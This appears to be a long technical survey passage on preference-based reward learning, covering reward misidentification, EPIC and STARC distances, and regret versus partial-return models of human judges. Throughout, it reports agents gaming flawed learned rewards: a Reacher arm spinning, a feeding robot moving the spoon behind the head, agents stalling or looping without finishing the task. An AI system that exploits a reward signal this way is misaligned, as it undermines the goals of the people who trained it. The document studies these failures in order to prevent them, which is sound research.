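Tien, He and colleagues (2022) were the first to study the problem systematically, in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot has to bring a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, a robot has to scratch a spot on a person's arm.

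For each task, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward and then made it choose random actions between 0 and 100 per cent of the time. This produced 324 trajectories that ranged from expert to fully random. A synthetic oracle compared every pair, which gave 52,326 comparisons of whole trajectories. Another 60 trajectories supplied 1,770 comparisons for testing. The reward model's inputs contained all the information needed to work out the true reward.

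Tien and colleagues then trained agents on the finished reward model for one million steps, and trained others on the true reward for comparison. They averaged the results over three runs with different random seeds.

| Task | Test accuracy of the reward model | Success rate after training on the learned reward | Success rate after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
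| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

A weak policy search could also produce low success rates. To check for this, Tien and colleagues scored both kinds of agent with both rewards. If the search had failed, the successful agent should have had the higher learned return. Instead, it had the lower one in all three tasks:

| Task | Agent trained on | Learned return | True return |
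|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | Learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 |
| | True reward | 3.4 | −5.6 |
| Feeding | Learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 |
| | True reward | 124.0 | 128.9 |
| Itch Scratching | Learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 |
| | True reward | 10.3 | 248.4 |

The same check gave a different result for Half-Cheetah, the two-legged runner. With the largest dataset, an agent trained on the learned reward again did badly, with a true return of 1,237 compared with 3,447 for the better runner. But the learned reward ranked the two correctly, giving the better runner 816 and the worse one 191, so the failure came from the policy search. Tien and colleagues think the reward model succeeded here because the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the model's inputs.

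### What the reward models had learned

To find the errors, Tien and colleagues measured how much the learned reward changed when each input changed slightly (a saliency map).

In the Reacher task, an agent trained on a learned reward folded up its arm and spun it as fast as it could. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the motor effort, but fast joint movement was correlated with slightly higher rewards in the training data, so the reward model gave a small reward for speed. This had little effect on the test, where the model correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target. Suppose that reaching the target earns 1 per step and each unit of joint speed earns 0.01. If speeds in the data never exceed 10, speed adds at most 0.1 per step and rarely changes which trajectory ranks higher. But an agent that spins at a speed of 300 earns 3 per step, which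 is more than it would earn for reaching the target at any speed in the data.

In the Feeding task, the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. Most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model could predict the labels from the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance. A spoon 20 centimetres in front of the mouth has a signed distance of −20. Moving it to 0 raises both the true reward and the learned reward. Moving it on to +20, behind the head, returns the true reward to its starting value, while the learned reward keeps rising.

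The scratching robot turned the last section of its arm in a circle and kept the tip near the itch without scratching it. Its reward model gave too much weight to the commands for two of the arm's joints and had also learned a signed distance.

Tien and colleagues use the term reward misidentification for cases where a reward model has a low test error but an agent trained on it does badly by the true reward. One common cause is a spurious correlation, in which an input is correlated with the preferred behaviour in the data but is not the reason for the preference. The feeding robot's error was different, because distance to the mouth does matter, but the model learned the wrong relationship between distance and reward.

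### What made the failures better or worse

Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved the Reacher agent. Its performance fell almost linearly as more of these inputs were left in. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help in Feeding, where the main error involved a relevant input.

Larger reward models did not reliably improve the trained agents. Increasing network size helped steadily only on the Feeding task with the largest dataset. With 780 comparisons, larger networks made the agents worse, as expected with so little data.

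In these experiments, reward models trained on labels from either of two simulated judges had test accuracy at least as high as models trained on perfect labels, but they produced far worse agents. One judge chose at random in proportion to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so most of its mistakes were on close pairs, and under 3 per cent of its labels were wrong. The other skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor. Some models with a validation accuracy of 0.995 led to worse behaviour than models with an accuracy of 0.985 that had trained on less data.

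More data also had a mixed effect in Reacher, even without label errors. Increasing the number of comparisons from 7,140 to 52,326 raised the reward model's test accuracy from 0.962 to 0.966 and the agent's success rate from 5 to 10 per cent, but the agent's true return fell from −11.9 to −42.7. Both the success rate and the return remained far below those of an agent trained on the true reward.

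Hiding information harmed the reward model much more than the policy. When Tien and colleagues removed the inputs that described the food, an agent trained on the true reward still fed the person in 99 per cent of attempts. It could learn a steady movement without seeing the food, as long as the reward reflected spills. An agent trained on a learned reward without those inputs succeeded in 4 per cent of attempts. It brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. With the inputs restored, success rose to 97 per cent. The figure in the main experiment was 60 per cent, so results on this task evidently vary between set-ups.

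Reward learning failed on the Itch Scratching task even with clean labels, more data, a larger model and no irrelevant inputs. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, has moved far enough since the last contact and does not press too hard. The reward model had all the measurements but did not learn to combine them. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added a single input indicating whether a scratch had just happened.

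Tien and colleagues also ran a preliminary test of collecting labels during training. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with older ones, and updated the reward model and the policy. The reward model's test error was very low, but the agent still performed poorly. A penalty for straying from the training data also failed.

### How one rare error can decide the outcome

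Accuracy is an average over the test data, so an error on rare behaviour hardly affects it. Optimisation can turn that rare behaviour into the agent's usual behaviour. In this invented example, the reward model makes only one mistake:

| Behaviour | Share of the data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flailing | 59% | 0 | 0 |
| Reaching | 40% | 10 | 10 |
| Spinning | 1% | −5 | 12 |

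The model ranks any pair of different behaviours correctly unless one of them is spinning. Spinning appears in 4 per cent of these pairs, so the model is 96 per cent accurate. But an agent that maximises the learned reward will always spin, which earns a true reward of −5, the lowest available, when it could have earned 10.

If spinning made up half a per cent of the data, accuracy would rise to 98 per cent, and if it never appeared, accuracy would be perfect. In either case, a model that still gave spinning a reward of 12 would train the agent to spin. Accuracy can therefore improve because the test data are less varied.

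The direction of the error also matters. If the model had scored spinning at −30, its error would have been 25 instead of 17, but the agent would have learned to reach. An optimiser settles on bad behaviour if the model overrates it, but avoids it if the model underrates it. Underrating good behaviour can also do harm by making worse behaviour look better in comparison.

### What a low error guarantees

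Fluri, Lang and colleagues proved general results about this gap in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). They measure a reward model's error as the average difference between the learned and true rewards over the data distribution, divided by the range of the true reward. A policy's regret is the true return it loses compared with the best policy, scaled so that the best policy has a regret of 0 and the worst has a regret of 1. In the example, the average error is 0.17 on a range of 15, or 1.1 per cent, but the agent's regret is 1.

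The positive result assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a data distribution that gives every combination of the two a probability above zero. For any such distribution and any limit on regret, a small enough average error in the learned reward guarantees that a policy optimal for that reward stays within the limit. Each combination makes up a fixed share of the data, so a large error in any one of them would raise the average, and reducing the average far enough makes the reward accurate everywhere.

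A reward model's average error may have to be extremely small to guarantee that the agent behaves as intended. In the example, the agent chooses spinning over reaching only if the model's errors close the 15-point gap between them. The smallest average error that can close it comes from overrating spinning, which makes up 1 per cent of the data, so any average error below 1 per cent of the range guarantees that the agent will reach. If spinning made up one millionth of the data, the error would have to be below one millionth of the range. Tasks with many steps require even smaller errors, because errors add up along a trajectory.

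The negative result is that for any error above zero, however small, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can achieve that error and still make a bad policy optimal. This can happen when the situations and actions a bad policy uses make up a smaller share of the data than the permitted error. The model could be exactly right about everything else and give those few combinations the highest possible reward. Fluri and colleagues found that similar problems persist when training also penalises a policy for moving away from a reference policy.

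These worst-case results prove that a harmful reward model can fit the data well, but not that a neural network will learn it. They also concern the expected error over the whole distribution, which a test set of 1,770 comparisons can only estimate. If a behaviour appears in one trajectory in a million, a test of that size will almost certainly miss it.

### Comparing the reward functions themselves

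In a benchmark where the true reward is known, researchers can compare it with the learned reward directly. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to do this, partly because a trained agent may behave well even when the learned reward is wrong. Suppose a person ranks three places A, B, C and the model ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A under either ranking, so the error appears only when A becomes unreachable and the agent chooses C over B.

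Subtracting one reward from the other is a poor comparison, because very different numbers can lead to the same behaviour. Doubling every reward changes nothing that matters. Neither does potential-based shaping, whose rewards cancel out. Gleave and colleagues' measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first removes any shaping by replacing each reward with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

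Here the agent takes action a in situation s and arrives in s′, γ is the discount factor, and E is an average over situations S and S′ and actions A drawn at random. The first two terms in the average cancel the shaping attached to s′ and s, and the last removes any constant. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards, which ignores their scale:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

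The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

The correlation depends on the set of behaviour it is measured over, and a poorly chosen set brings back the problem with accuracy. Gleave and colleagues showed this with a reward called Mirage, in a task where a point has to move round a wall to a goal. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. They compared Mirage with a reward learned from preferences. An agent trained on the true reward had a return of −5.19.

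| | Mirage | Learned from preferences |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC distance, random behaviour | 0.017 | 0.069 |
| EPIC distance, expert behaviour | 0.00005 | 0.100 |
| EPIC distance, mixture of the two | 0.397 | 0.057 |
| True return of an agent trained on it | −30.4 | −5.57 |

Random behaviour rarely reaches the false goal, and an expert has no reason to go there. Only the mixture of the two exposed the error, because it gets round the wall and then wanders.

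Tien and colleagues found the same dependence in Feeding. When measured on the behaviour in the comparisons, rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward (a distance of 0.136) than rewards learned from clean labels (0.165). On the behaviour during reinforcement learning, the order reversed, with distances of 0.164 for noisy labels and 0.130 for clean ones. A larger network also scored better than a smaller one on the behaviour in the comparisons, but worse on the behaviour during reinforcement learning.

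Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret, but the limit includes a factor K. For finite tasks, K must be large enough that no transition is more than K times as likely under either reward's optimal policy as in the data used for the comparison. If either policy makes a transition absent from the data, no finite K works and there is no guarantee. Fluri and colleagues' results have a similar condition.

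Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, argue that EPIC's guarantee also measures the wrong quantity, because it does not compare regret with the range of returns that policies can achieve. Two rewards can have a small EPIC distance even when a policy optimized for one loses most of that range under the other. Their STARC measures account for the environment's dynamics, so impossible transitions cannot distort the comparison. They proved that, for finite tasks, a small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the matching version of STARC.

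Estimating the distance is harder in a continuous task. In Reacher, a shaped version of the true reward should have had a STARC distance of 0 from the true reward, but the estimate from samples was about 0.90. The estimate for the exact opposite of the true reward was 1.71. The estimates still ranked the rewards sensibly. Both EPIC and STARC also need the true reward or a trusted substitute, so they are mainly useful for testing methods. Someone with only human comparisons cannot calculate how far the learned reward is from the intended goal.

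### Shortcuts in fixed datasets

A spurious correlation is especially hard to detect when all the labels come from a fixed dataset that contains no counterexamples. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid-world tasks to study this in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks to the goal and stops there, still water predicts success. A reward model may therefore reward still water, which the agent can achieve by standing still anywhere.

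The standard method's results varied widely between runs. In a version with a strip of lava to cross, its return over five runs averaged 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8. Chen and colleagues found that the methods differed mainly in how many runs learned the spurious goal. Their own method, which chooses trajectories to reduce uncertainty and sorts them into a complete ranking, averaged 17.7, with a standard deviation of 2.0. Five runs are few for comparing averages, and Chen and colleagues say their statistical evidence is not particularly strong.

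Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) measured such a shortcut in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. A simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, and within each task the larger cube always had the same colour during training. They then swapped the colours. For picking up the cube, the accuracy of a standard reward model fell from 0.980 to 0.540, close to guessing. When the model saw camera images instead of measurements, its accuracy fell from 0.833 to 0.167, which is worse than guessing, because it mostly chose the cube with the colour that the larger cube had in training.

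Increasing the comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 helped standard models only slightly, since the extra pairs contained the same correlation. Training on more varied tasks helped more. When one model trained on four tasks, two with a larger red cube and two with a larger blue one, its accuracy on swapped colours was 0.707 for the cube pick-up task with measurements as input.

Hwang and colleagues also gave the model a reason with each label, such as "the cube is larger". Their method splits the learned reward into a part that matches the reason and a remainder, and trains the first part to explain the preference. With two tasks, accuracy on the swapped colours rose from 0.600 to 0.820, and to 0.913 with 2,000 comparisons per task. A program wrote the reasons, and people's explanations may be less consistent.

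The same kind of error occurs in language tasks. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a reward model trained to pick the odd one out of five foods, four from one category and one from another. A model trained on fruit could succeed by learning to pick whatever was not fruit, instead of finding the item that differed from the others. On new categories, its accuracy was often close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

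### Does accuracy predict how well the agent will do?

A reward model's accuracy still gives some indication of how well the resulting policy will perform. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested this with language models in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels reversed, then used each in turn as the true reward for the other nine. The rank correlation between the reward model's accuracy and the policy's performance was 0.75 when a language model chose the highest-scoring of several answers, and 0.61 with reinforcement learning, which optimises more aggressively. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies.

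For reinforcement learning, a reward model's accuracy was most informative when the test compared very good answers with middling ones. Training moves the policy towards high-scoring answers, so the reward model needs to be accurate on those answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) similarly warns that a benchmark can mislead if its answers differ from those the policy produces.

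Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) found a weaker relationship in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and used another reward model as the true reward. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Wen and colleagues' reward models differed mainly in the number of reversed labels, which may have made accuracy a better predictor of improvement in their experiment.

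Shang and colleagues explain part of the gap by examining how each reward-model error affects the policy. An error usually does no harm if the wrongly scored answer still scores below the policy's current average, because training makes that answer less likely anyway. An error can even help. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all others have −1, and the policy starts out much more likely to give the mediocre answer. When trained on the true reward, the policy first concentrates on the mediocre answer and can stay there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives that answer −1, the policy moves straight to the best one.

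They used this idea to adjust the accuracy test so that a wrong ranking doesn't count as an error when every rejected answer scores below the policy's average. The adjusted test usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was still below 0.4.

Shang and colleagues also proved that errors on answers the policy is very unlikely to give have a negligible effect. This does not contradict the Reacher arm's behavior, even though its spinning was far outside the training data, because the proof covers only a limited training time and a simplified policy that chooses from a fixed list of answers to one question. The longer the training, the less likely those answers must be at the start for the errors to remain negligible. The Reacher arm could reach extreme speeds gradually, because its reward model gave slightly more reward for each small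 increase in speed.

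## What do comparisons of short clips leave out about the goal?

Even unlimited honest labels would leave parts of the goal undetermined. A comparison gives the order of two clips but not the size of the difference, and comparisons of equally long clips cannot show whether it is better to finish a task or to keep going. The judge may also base her choice on something outside the clip, such as a crash that is about to happen, but in the standard reward model her choice depends only on the steps she saw.

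### Order without size

Ibarz and colleagues point out that comparing a clip with a reward of 10 to one with a reward of 11 produces the same label as comparing it to one with a reward of 100. To learn that 100 is much larger than 10, the reward model needs pairs that link them through intermediate rewards, and whether it gets those pairs is a matter of chance. If 50 beats 10 in one pair and 100 beats 50 in another, the model has to fit two gaps between 10 and 100, so it tends to place them further apart.

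In Enduro, giving small and large differences between clips equal weight did little harm. Points accumulate continuously with the car's speed, so two very similar clips often differ by a single point, and the oracle picks a winner instead of declaring a tie. That label counts as much as one that separates a clean drive from a crash. The reward model's loss stayed at more than four times the lowest value the labels allowed, but the agent drove well because the model had learned the important events, such as crashes, even though it missed many of the one-point differences.

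The size of rewards matters more when an agent has to weigh one outcome against another. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a gamble. A safe action always earns 0. A risky action wins or loses with equal probability, and losing earns −10. If winning earns 11, the gamble averages 0.5 and the agent should take it. If winning earns 9, the gamble averages −0.5 and the agent should play safe. A judge who always prefers the higher total gives the same labels in both cases, because winning beats playing safe and playing safe beats losing, so the agent can't learn which action is better from any number of these labels.

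A less consistent judge would reveal more about the size of the gap between two clips, because under the Bradley-Terry formula she makes more mistakes when the clips are close in reward. But mistakes quickly become rare as the gap grows, which makes large gaps hard to tell apart. She would wrongly prefer safety to a win of 9 about once in 8,100 comparisons, and to a win of 11 about once in 60,000. If all the rewards were ten times smaller, she would choose the win 71 per cent of the time in the first case and 75 per cent in the second, a difference that a thousand or so labels could detect. This works only if her mistakes follow the formula. The synthetic oracle makes no mistakes, so its labels can't reveal the size of the gap in this way.

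### Why the Seaquest agent never surfaced

In Seaquest, the submarine shoots enemies and picks up divers, which it has to bring to the surface. The agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained on comparisons never learned to surface. Demonstrations did not solve the problem. Agents scored about 500 with them and about 1,000 without them.

Ibarz and colleagues give two causes. The first is that removing episode endings made it advantageous to stay underwater. The second is that collecting all the divers and bringing them up is worth far more than shooting enemies, but the comparisons did not capture how much more.

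Suppose that each enemy is worth 1 point, a full load of divers is worth 20, and a 1.7-second clip never shows more than three hits. The oracle prefers a clip of the delivery to any clip of shooting, and a reward model that values the delivery at 4 ranks every such pair correctly. If surfacing takes as long as shooting five enemies, an agent that surfaces instead of shooting loses 1 point of learned reward but gains 15 points in the game. Training may push the delivery's value somewhat above 4, because that makes the model more confident, but the labels don't indicate that the value should be 20. A longer clip could compare one delivery with ten or fifteen hits, which would narrow the range of values that fit the labels.

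Nobody tested the two causes separately, so it is unclear how much of the lost score belongs to each.

### Adding a constant to every step

Adding the same constant to the reward of every step doesn't change the predicted preference between two clips of equal length, but it can reverse what the agent should do.

Take a delivery robot that loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a door, where the episode ends, and 2 points for a step over a bump. A clip of three smooth steps totals −3, and one with a bump totals −4. Now add 2 to every step. The totals become 3 and 2, the gap is still 1, and the judge still has a 73 per cent chance of preferring the smooth clip. For whole episodes, without discounting, the effect is very different:

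| Behaviour | Steps before the episode ends | Original return | Return after adding 2 per step | Return after adding 2, if every episode lasts 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the door | 5 | −5 | 5 | 195 |
| Takes a detour | 20 | −20 | 20 | 180 |
| Circles until time runs out | 100 | −100 | 100 | 100 |

With the constant added, the robot does best by never arriving. This problem disappears when all episodes have the same length, as the last column shows. The robot that arrives early waits at the door for the remaining steps, each of which also gains 2 points, so every return rises by 200 and the order stays the same. Knox and colleagues suspect this is part of why researchers so often force their tasks to a fixed length. But hiding the end of an episode causes its own problem, as Seaquest shows.

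Another solution is to compare clips that end early with clips that do not, and to fix the reward after the end at zero. A clip in which the robot reaches the door on its first step totals −1 under the original reward, which is better than −3 for three ordinary steps. After the shift it totals 1, which is worse than 3. The judge's choice between the two clips therefore helps determine the constant. In a study with human judges, Knox and colleagues collected a second batch of labels just to supply such pairs. Without that batch, the standard method produced a policy that did worse than moving at random.

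### Rewards inside the clip, or the quality of decisions?

The standard reward model assumes that people compare the partial returns of the two clips:

partial return = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁

Knox and colleagues think people often judge something else, namely how well the agent acted given its situation. They call their alternative segment regret. Let V\*(s) be the return that the best possible policy would earn from situation s onwards. If every action has only one possible result, the regret of a clip that starts in s₀ and ends in sₙ is:

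regret = V\*(s₀) − (partial return + V\*(sₙ))

Regret is the return that the agent threw away during the clip. It is zero if every action was the best available and positive otherwise. The probability that the judge prefers clip 1 has the same form as before, with regret in place of the sum and the sign reversed:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret₂ − regret₁)))

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car drives towards the wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. Suppose that a scrape costs 1 and a crash costs 100:

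| | Drives at the wall | Escapes with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Best return available at the start | 0 | −1 |
| Reward inside the clip | 0 | −1 |
| Best return available at the end | −100 | 0 |
| Regret | 100 | 0 |

The doomed car is better by 1 point when measured by partial return, but the escape is better by 100 when measured by regret, and most people would presumably prefer the escape. The two measures also differ in games such as chess and football, where the reward may be constant until the end. In a task with a reward of −1 per step, two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2, but their regrets are 0 and 4.

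When actions have uncertain results, the measure has to separate the decision from luck. It then uses Q\*(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards:

regret = Σ (V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ))

Under this version, buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even in a clip where the ticket wins, whereas partial return favours the winning clip.

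### What unlimited labels can determine

A way of judging clips is identifiable if infinitely many labels on every possible pair of clips are enough to find a reward with the same best policies as the true one. Knox and colleagues prove that regret is identifiable. Clips with zero regret rank above all others, and they are exactly the clips that contain only best actions, so the labels show which actions are best in every situation.

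They also prove that partial return can fail this test in three settings. The first is the error-free judge in the gamble above, and the second is the added constant when episodes vary in length. The third is clips of a single step, which give no information about the discount factor because comparisons between them come out the same whatever its value. Suppose an agent can take 1 point now or 3 points two steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward is worth 2.43 and the agent should wait, but with 0.5 it is worth 0.75 and the agent should take the 1 point now.

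These proofs assume that the judge follows the model exactly. Under the regret model, she must be able to tell which actions are best, which is hard to assume when people want the agent to outperform them. The result also guarantees only that the learned reward has the same best policies as the true reward in the same environment, not that it recovers the size of each reward.

### How fifty people judged

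Knox and colleagues tested which model better fits real choices by recruiting people online to judge a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Players gained 50 for reaching the destination and 1 for a coin. They lost 50 for hitting a sheep, 1 for a roadblock, 1 per step on ordinary road, and 2 per step on brick road. Participants learned these values as dollar amounts, played practice rounds, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

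On comparisons held back for testing, random guessing gives a loss of 0.69, while the partial return model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. This means that guessing gives people's actual answers a probability of roughly 50 per cent, partial return 54 per cent and regret 57 per cent. The regret model described people's answers better, but both models left most of the variation unexplained.

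A more direct test used pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return. People tended to prefer the clip in which the agent's prospects improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. If they had considered only the rewards inside the clips, where each clip started and ended should not have affected their answers.

The choice of model mattered most when there were few comparisons. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal play more often. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal play, although the regret model usually scored slightly higher. In 100 randomly generated versions of the game, where each method learned from a program that judged exactly as that method assumed, the regret model did better at every dataset size.

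The delivery game suits regret learning because the researchers knew which features determined the reward, and the game was small enough to calculate the best policy for any candidate reward. The experiment supports the claim that people consider what comes after a clip ends, but it does not show that regret learning would work from the screen images of an Atari game.

### When advantage passes for reward

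The standard method often works even if people judge by regret, and Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. The optimal advantage of an action is Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), the negative of its regret. It is 0 for the best action in a given state and negative for every other. A reward model fitted to regret-based labels learns to approximate this advantage, and the agent then uses the approximation as its reward.

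Mistaking the advantage for a reward is harmless if the advantage is approximated perfectly. The most an agent can collect from any situation is 0, and it collects 0 only by choosing a best action every time, so the best policies are the same as under the true reward. The agent can even learn faster, because it finds out right after each action whether that action was good. In tests on 100 grid tasks, agents learned faster from the approximate advantage than from the true reward.

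The approximation can mislead when its highest value in a situation is not 0, and the unknown constant makes this likely. In a task with a reward of −1 per step, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0, standing still has −1 and a step away has −2. Adding 1.5 to each gives 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, which fit comparisons of equally long clips just as well. An agent that maximises the sum of these numbers can collect 0.5 per step forever by standing still, but one that picks the action with the highest number still walks to the goal.

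If any loop of behaviour has a positive total, the agent has a reason never to finish, but if every loop has a negative total, it will try to finish even when the true goal is to keep going. Knox and colleagues checked this rule in 1,080 runs that compared adding up the learned numbers with choosing the action with the highest number. The two methods performed differently in 75 runs, and the rule predicted the better one in 73. They had developed the rule on the same 90 grid tasks, so this is not an independent test. Including steps after the end of an episode in the clips brought the highest numbers closer to 0 but did not remove the problem.

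### Means that become ends

A judge may also value a clip for where it ends, without considering how good its starting situation was. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that this can be much more harmful. If the judge compares single steps from the same situation and includes the future she expects in her judgment, the standard method learns the value of each situation and treats it as a reward. This reward makes a useful stage on the way to the goal worth reaching for its own sake.

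Their example has a starting point, a halfway point and a goal. The agent earns 0 per step at the start, −1 per step at the halfway point, and a large reward at the goal, after which it returns to the start. Suppose the goal's reward is 100 and the agent has a 1 per cent chance of leaving the start at each step. The best policy is to keep repeating this loop, which earns about 0.97 per step on average.

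Now suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives 5 for the halfway point, a twentieth of the reward for the goal. Going round earns about 1.03 per step in learned reward, but staying at the halfway point earns 5 per step. So the agent stays there, and its true return is −1 per step, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight mixture of value and reward leads to this result if the goal is rewarding enough and hard enough to revisit.

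Advantage avoids this problem because it compares each action with the best alternative. Although the halfway point has a high value, waiting there has an advantage of about −1.97 per step, since the agent loses 1 and forgoes an average of 0.97.

Marklund and colleagues compare this with the agent in Montezuma's Revenge that stays on the top rung of a ladder instead of taking the key. The behaviour matches, but the reward model's poor timing probably caused it, since the synthetic oracle that labelled those clips did not look ahead. Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder. If it were rewarded for getting a patient to resist a compulsion briefly, it could repeat that exercise indefinitely and never move on to the longer periods needed for a cure.

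### What the judge expects to happen next

Both regret and value depend on what the judge believes about the future. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a person who wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly. She wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge will reappear on the right, next to the treasure, so she prefers a clip in which it moves left. A learning algorithm that models her preference as based on regret, and correctly treats the edge as a dead end, will infer that she wants the robot at the left edge. Unlike the people who judged the robot hand, she sees the clip correctly, but she is wrong about what would happen next.

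Marklund and Van Roy propose modeling the judge's choice as partial return plus V(sₙ), where V is her own forecast and may be wrong. The learner fits the reward and the forecast as separate functions, then discards the forecast. The table shows whether unlimited labels would produce a reward that matches the judge's goal. For a judge who uses regret, the table assumes the learner knows how the environment works.

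| How the judge chooses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes partial return plus a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not in general | Yes |
| Regret | Only if her beliefs are correct | Only if her beliefs are correct | Only if her beliefs are correct |
| Partial return plus a forecast | Not in general | Not in general | Yes |

The more flexible model needs many labels. On a grid of 25 cells, with simulated judges, it took about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error in the reward to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is more than twice as many as Ibarz and colleagues used for one Atari game. Learning was faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same cell, because the forecast is then the same for both and cancels out. Such pairs are easy to arrange on a small grid but would be rare in a video game.

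### Teaching judges to fit the model

Researchers can also keep the preference model and ask people to judge clips the way it assumes. The contractors who labelled Atari clips, for example, were told to consider only what happened in the clip. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this approach with variants of the delivery game. They showed people each clip's partial return or regret, trained them to calculate one of the two, or changed the question they were asked. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" was meant to get people to judge by partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" by regret. Control groups received no such guidance.

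| Change | Target | Choices moved towards the target | Learned reward improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures on screen | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training in the same game | Partial return | Yes | No |
| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training in a different game | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | No | Yes |
| New question | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | Slightly, not significant | Yes |

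Researchers can show labellers the figures only when they know the true reward, which makes that experiment a proof of concept. The groups that saw figures also labelled about three times as many pairs in which one clip ended early, which may explain part of the improvement in their learned rewards. The later experiments gave every group the same pairs.

Training people to use partial return made their choices fit the standard model better but made the learned reward worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the limits on what partial return can identify. Even when people follow the model more closely, their choices cannot supply information that the model leaves out.

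Training people to use regret did not carry over to a new game, perhaps because calculating it tired them. But the untrained group's choices in that game fitted regret better than the trained group's choices fitted partial return. In a version with random teleportation, asking about decision-making had no significant effect on choices. Another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people count lucky outcomes, but it moved their choices significantly towards regret.

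In the training and question experiments, the researchers excluded 19 of 49 participants from one and 33 of 60 from another for poor understanding or inattention, which left only nine or ten people per group. They judged the improvement in learned rewards by inspecting performance curves, without a statistical test. The results are a good reason to test a question's wording before collecting thousands of labels, but they don't establish which wording is best.

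### The case for simple sums, and for longer clips

Partial return remains attractive because it is easy to learn with, since training only requires adding up the reward model's outputs over each clip. A regret model also requires the best policy for the current reward, and that policy changes whenever the reward does. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, along with the large body of research built on simple sums. Partial return has also worked well in practice, and in the delivery game it reached near-optimal play once it had enough labels of the right kind. It is therefore a sound starting point, particularly when episodes have a fixed length and important rewards occur within the clips. Its good performance is weaker evidence that the learned numbers represent what people want, since Knox and colleagues show that an agent can perform well when those numbers are not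 rewards at all.

Much of the disagreement about how people judge clips would disappear if they compared whole trajectories. When two trajectories start in the same situation, run to the end of the task and involve no chance, there is nothing left to forecast, so regret and partial return give the same preferences. People comparing whole trajectories can also weigh a rare, large reward against many small ones, which they could not do with the short Seaquest clips.

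Comparing complete games would take a judge much longer than comparing short clips. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that a person can label about 750 pairs of short clips in an hour. Their expert's Seaquest games lasted about nine minutes each, so watching a pair would take 18 minutes. In the nine hours needed to label 6,800 pairs of short clips, a judge could compare about 30 pairs of complete games.

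The model would also have to infer the rewards for about 16,000 steps from each of those 30 labels. Gao and colleagues found that rewards were nearly flat even within much shorter clips. They attribute this to the model being able to fit a label by making the preferred clip's total reward slightly higher, without finding the moments that mattered.

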